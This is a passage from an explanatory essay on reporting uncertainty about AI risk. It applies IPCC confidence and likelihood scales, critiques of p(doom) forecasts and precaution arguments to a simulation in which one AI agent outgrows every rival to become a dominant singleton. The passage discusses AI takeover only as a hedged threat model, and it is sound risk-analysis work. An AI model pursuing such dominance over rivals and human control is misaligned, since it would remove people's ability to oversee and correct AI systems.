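A simulation can also suggest what to measure. In another of Langley's experiments, a newcomer trying to overtake the established leader needed three times the leader's original capability when the leader crossed the threshold, 19 times after 1.1 time units, and 2,356 times after 2.1 units. If real AI developers were going through something similar, latecomers would find it increasingly hard to catch up, and observers could look for that.

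### How climate scientists report uncertainty

Climate scientists also have to project further ahead than they can test. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses one scale for how well the evidence supports a finding and another for how probable an outcome is. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out this scheme, which the IPCC kept for its sixth assessment.

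The first scale is confidence. The authors of a chapter rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They then combine these judgements into a level of confidence from very low to very high. There is no formula for this, and the guidance warns against reading confidence as a probability. The second scale is likelihood:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
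| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The IPCC used both scales to describe how much the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. It judged the warming very likely to be between 2 °C and 5 °C, with high confidence in the lower limit but only medium confidence in the upper one, a difference that a single probability would not have shown.

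The IPCC also allows for errors in its sources. *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (Dethier, 2023) describes how the IPCC combined three studies of the warming that humans had caused by 2010–2019. Each study gave a 90 per cent range. The IPCC chose a range wide enough to cover all three, from 0.8 to 1.3 °C, but called it only "likely". Thompson and Smith report that, for temperatures in 2100, the IPCC gave the outcome only about a two-thirds chance of falling within the models' central 90 per cent range. If the outcome always fell outside that range when the models were inadequate, this would correspond to a P(A) of about 0.74. Unlike Langley's model, climate models rest on well-tested physics, and scientists can compare them with past climates.

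The scheme has critics. Dethier finds that the IPCC calculates likelihoods with two kinds of statistics whose probabilities mean different things, and argues that the terms express only how well a hypothesis scores against the evidence by some method. *Confident, likely, or both* notes complaints that the scales are not clearly distinct and that IPCC authors apply them inconsistently.

Even so, the guidance helps in drafting a statement of Langley's claim. It recommends rating a conditional finding separately from its condition. It allows authors to state a finding as fact when the evidence is overwhelming. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors should report just that, without a level of confidence. A statement along these lines might read:

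> The leader outgrows every rival without limit if agents start unequal, share resources by Langley's rule, follow the same growth equation without random shocks, and can reach a threshold above which β is negative. Real AI systems may be able to reach such a threshold (limited evidence, low agreement). One AI agent may come to dominate all others in the long run (limited evidence, low agreement).

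The first sentence needs no qualification because algebra proves it. The second reflects disagreement among researchers. For example, Ord argues that growth to infinity is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply, while METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI research could keep accelerating, at least for a while. The statement does not describe the threshold as "about as likely as not" because that phrase means a probability between 33 and 66 per cent, and the guidance therefore forbids using it to express a lack of knowledge.

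### Whether to give numbers at all

Thompson and Smith's "model-land" is the imaginary world in which a model is perfect. In model-land, a singleton in 300 runs out of 300 means a probability close to 1. Anyone who presents that as a real-world probability implicitly assumes that the model's structure is perfect. Before the financial crisis of 2007–8, many central banks used economic models with no financial sector, so no number of runs could have produced a banking collapse. Thompson and Smith call such an event a Big Surprise. They accept numbers that experts have adjusted for the chance of a Big Surprise, such as the IPCC's figure of two-thirds. Their objection therefore applies to Langley's 100 per cent but not to an openly subjective estimate of P(A).

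Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, go further. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways:

- **From past cases.** Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Human extinction caused by AI has no similar cases.
- **From a theory.** Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because physics and thousands of small impacts tell them how often large ones should occur. There is no comparable theory of AI progress and governance.
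- **From judgement.** In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

They argue that a good track record doesn't solve the problem, because it is weak evidence of skill with very rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. If the two answer different questions, a standard scoring method would need about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. That figure overstates the difficulty somewhat, because if both answer the same questions, much of the luck cancels out and about 100,000 forecasts are enough, or about 1,000 if every question concerns an event with a true probability below 1 per cent. But nobody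 has a thousand resolved forecasts about events comparable to an AI takeover.

Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of AI milestones can be useful, and that private decision makers may find forecasts of extinction helpful. But they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, which a guess does not provide. They want policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible. A reader replied under the essay that, given the uncertainty, policies should also do some good if the risk is high. The reader also asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, since that is also a judgement of probability, even without a number.

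A probability can be valid without earlier occurrences if the mechanism is known. Before the first nuclear test, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. This had never happened, but they understood the relevant physics. Some critics reject probabilities of AI catastrophe on the overly strict principle that a valid probability requires both earlier occurrences and a known mechanism, an argument recorded in *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of disagreements about AI risk. Narayanan and Kapoor make the better objection that forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither past cases nor a known mechanism to work from.

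In practice, people may also be estimating different things. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating "p(doom)", the probability of an AI catastrophe, and that "doom" can mean extinction, a permanent loss of control or the collapse of civilisation. Comparing two people's estimates may therefore not show whether they agree.

The main argument for using numbers is that people have to make decisions anyway. *Big Bang, Low Bar*, a 2023 paper on public risk assessment, compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. The paper notes that those engineers had no large statistical trials either. Doing nothing is also a choice, so decision makers have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities.

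*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) shows one careful way of doing this. It splits p(doom) into four component probabilities and analyses scenarios with different values for them. It calls finding the right values "a daunting task", reports no known expert estimates of the four components, and labels its own values as illustrations. The analysis can show what would follow from a given set of probabilities, and readers can substitute their own. People may still quote the final number without mentioning that the values behind it are illustrations.

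For many purposes, a model doesn't need to produce a probability. In *Why Model?*, Epstein (2008) lists sixteen reasons other than prediction for building one, including guiding data collection, identifying the most important uncertainties and disciplining policy debates. Epstein argues that anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war will unfold is already using a model, usually one whose assumptions are hidden. Like Yudkowsky, Epstein wants modellers to write those assumptions down.

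This is a good defence of Langley's project, though not of the word "inevitable". It also doesn't mean every model explains something. Epstein's example is plate tectonics, which explains earthquakes but can't predict when the next one will strike. Geologists have measured the plates moving, but nobody has observed Langley's threshold.

### Acting on weak evidence

High stakes can justify acting on weak evidence. Suppose a $1 million precaution would certainly prevent a disaster. If the disaster would cost $100 million, the precaution is worth buying when the probability of the disaster is above 1 per cent. If it would cost $10 billion, that threshold falls to 0.01 per cent. The larger loss lowers the probability needed to justify the precaution, but it doesn't make the disaster any more likely. Similarly, a serious possibility that *Challenger* would fail was enough reason to delay the launch,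 even without proof from the engineers that it would.

This reasoning can be taken too far. If the imagined disaster is bad enough, even a minute probability could seem to justify any precaution, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that the problem doesn't arise for AI because the probabilities people give for disaster are far from tiny. But Narayanan and Kapoor consider those estimates unjustified, so this answer won't persuade anyone who shares their view.

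Ord and colleagues answer a similar worry by pointing out that, although nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, not dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. Supporters of a precaution therefore need some reason to think it is more likely to prevent the disaster than to cause one. This is disputed for AI, where Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting development would probably make things worse. Research into whether Langley's threshold exists is easier to justify because it costs little and governments can stop it at any time.

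Climate scientists may report a finding because the possible harm is severe, but the severity does not change their confidence rating. Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to present findings with low or very low confidence only in areas of major concern, and to explain carefully why they included them. The IPCC also has a category for outcomes with a low or poorly known probability but a potentially severe impact. By the same standard, a government could fund research on the possibility of a singleton while still describing the evidence as limited.
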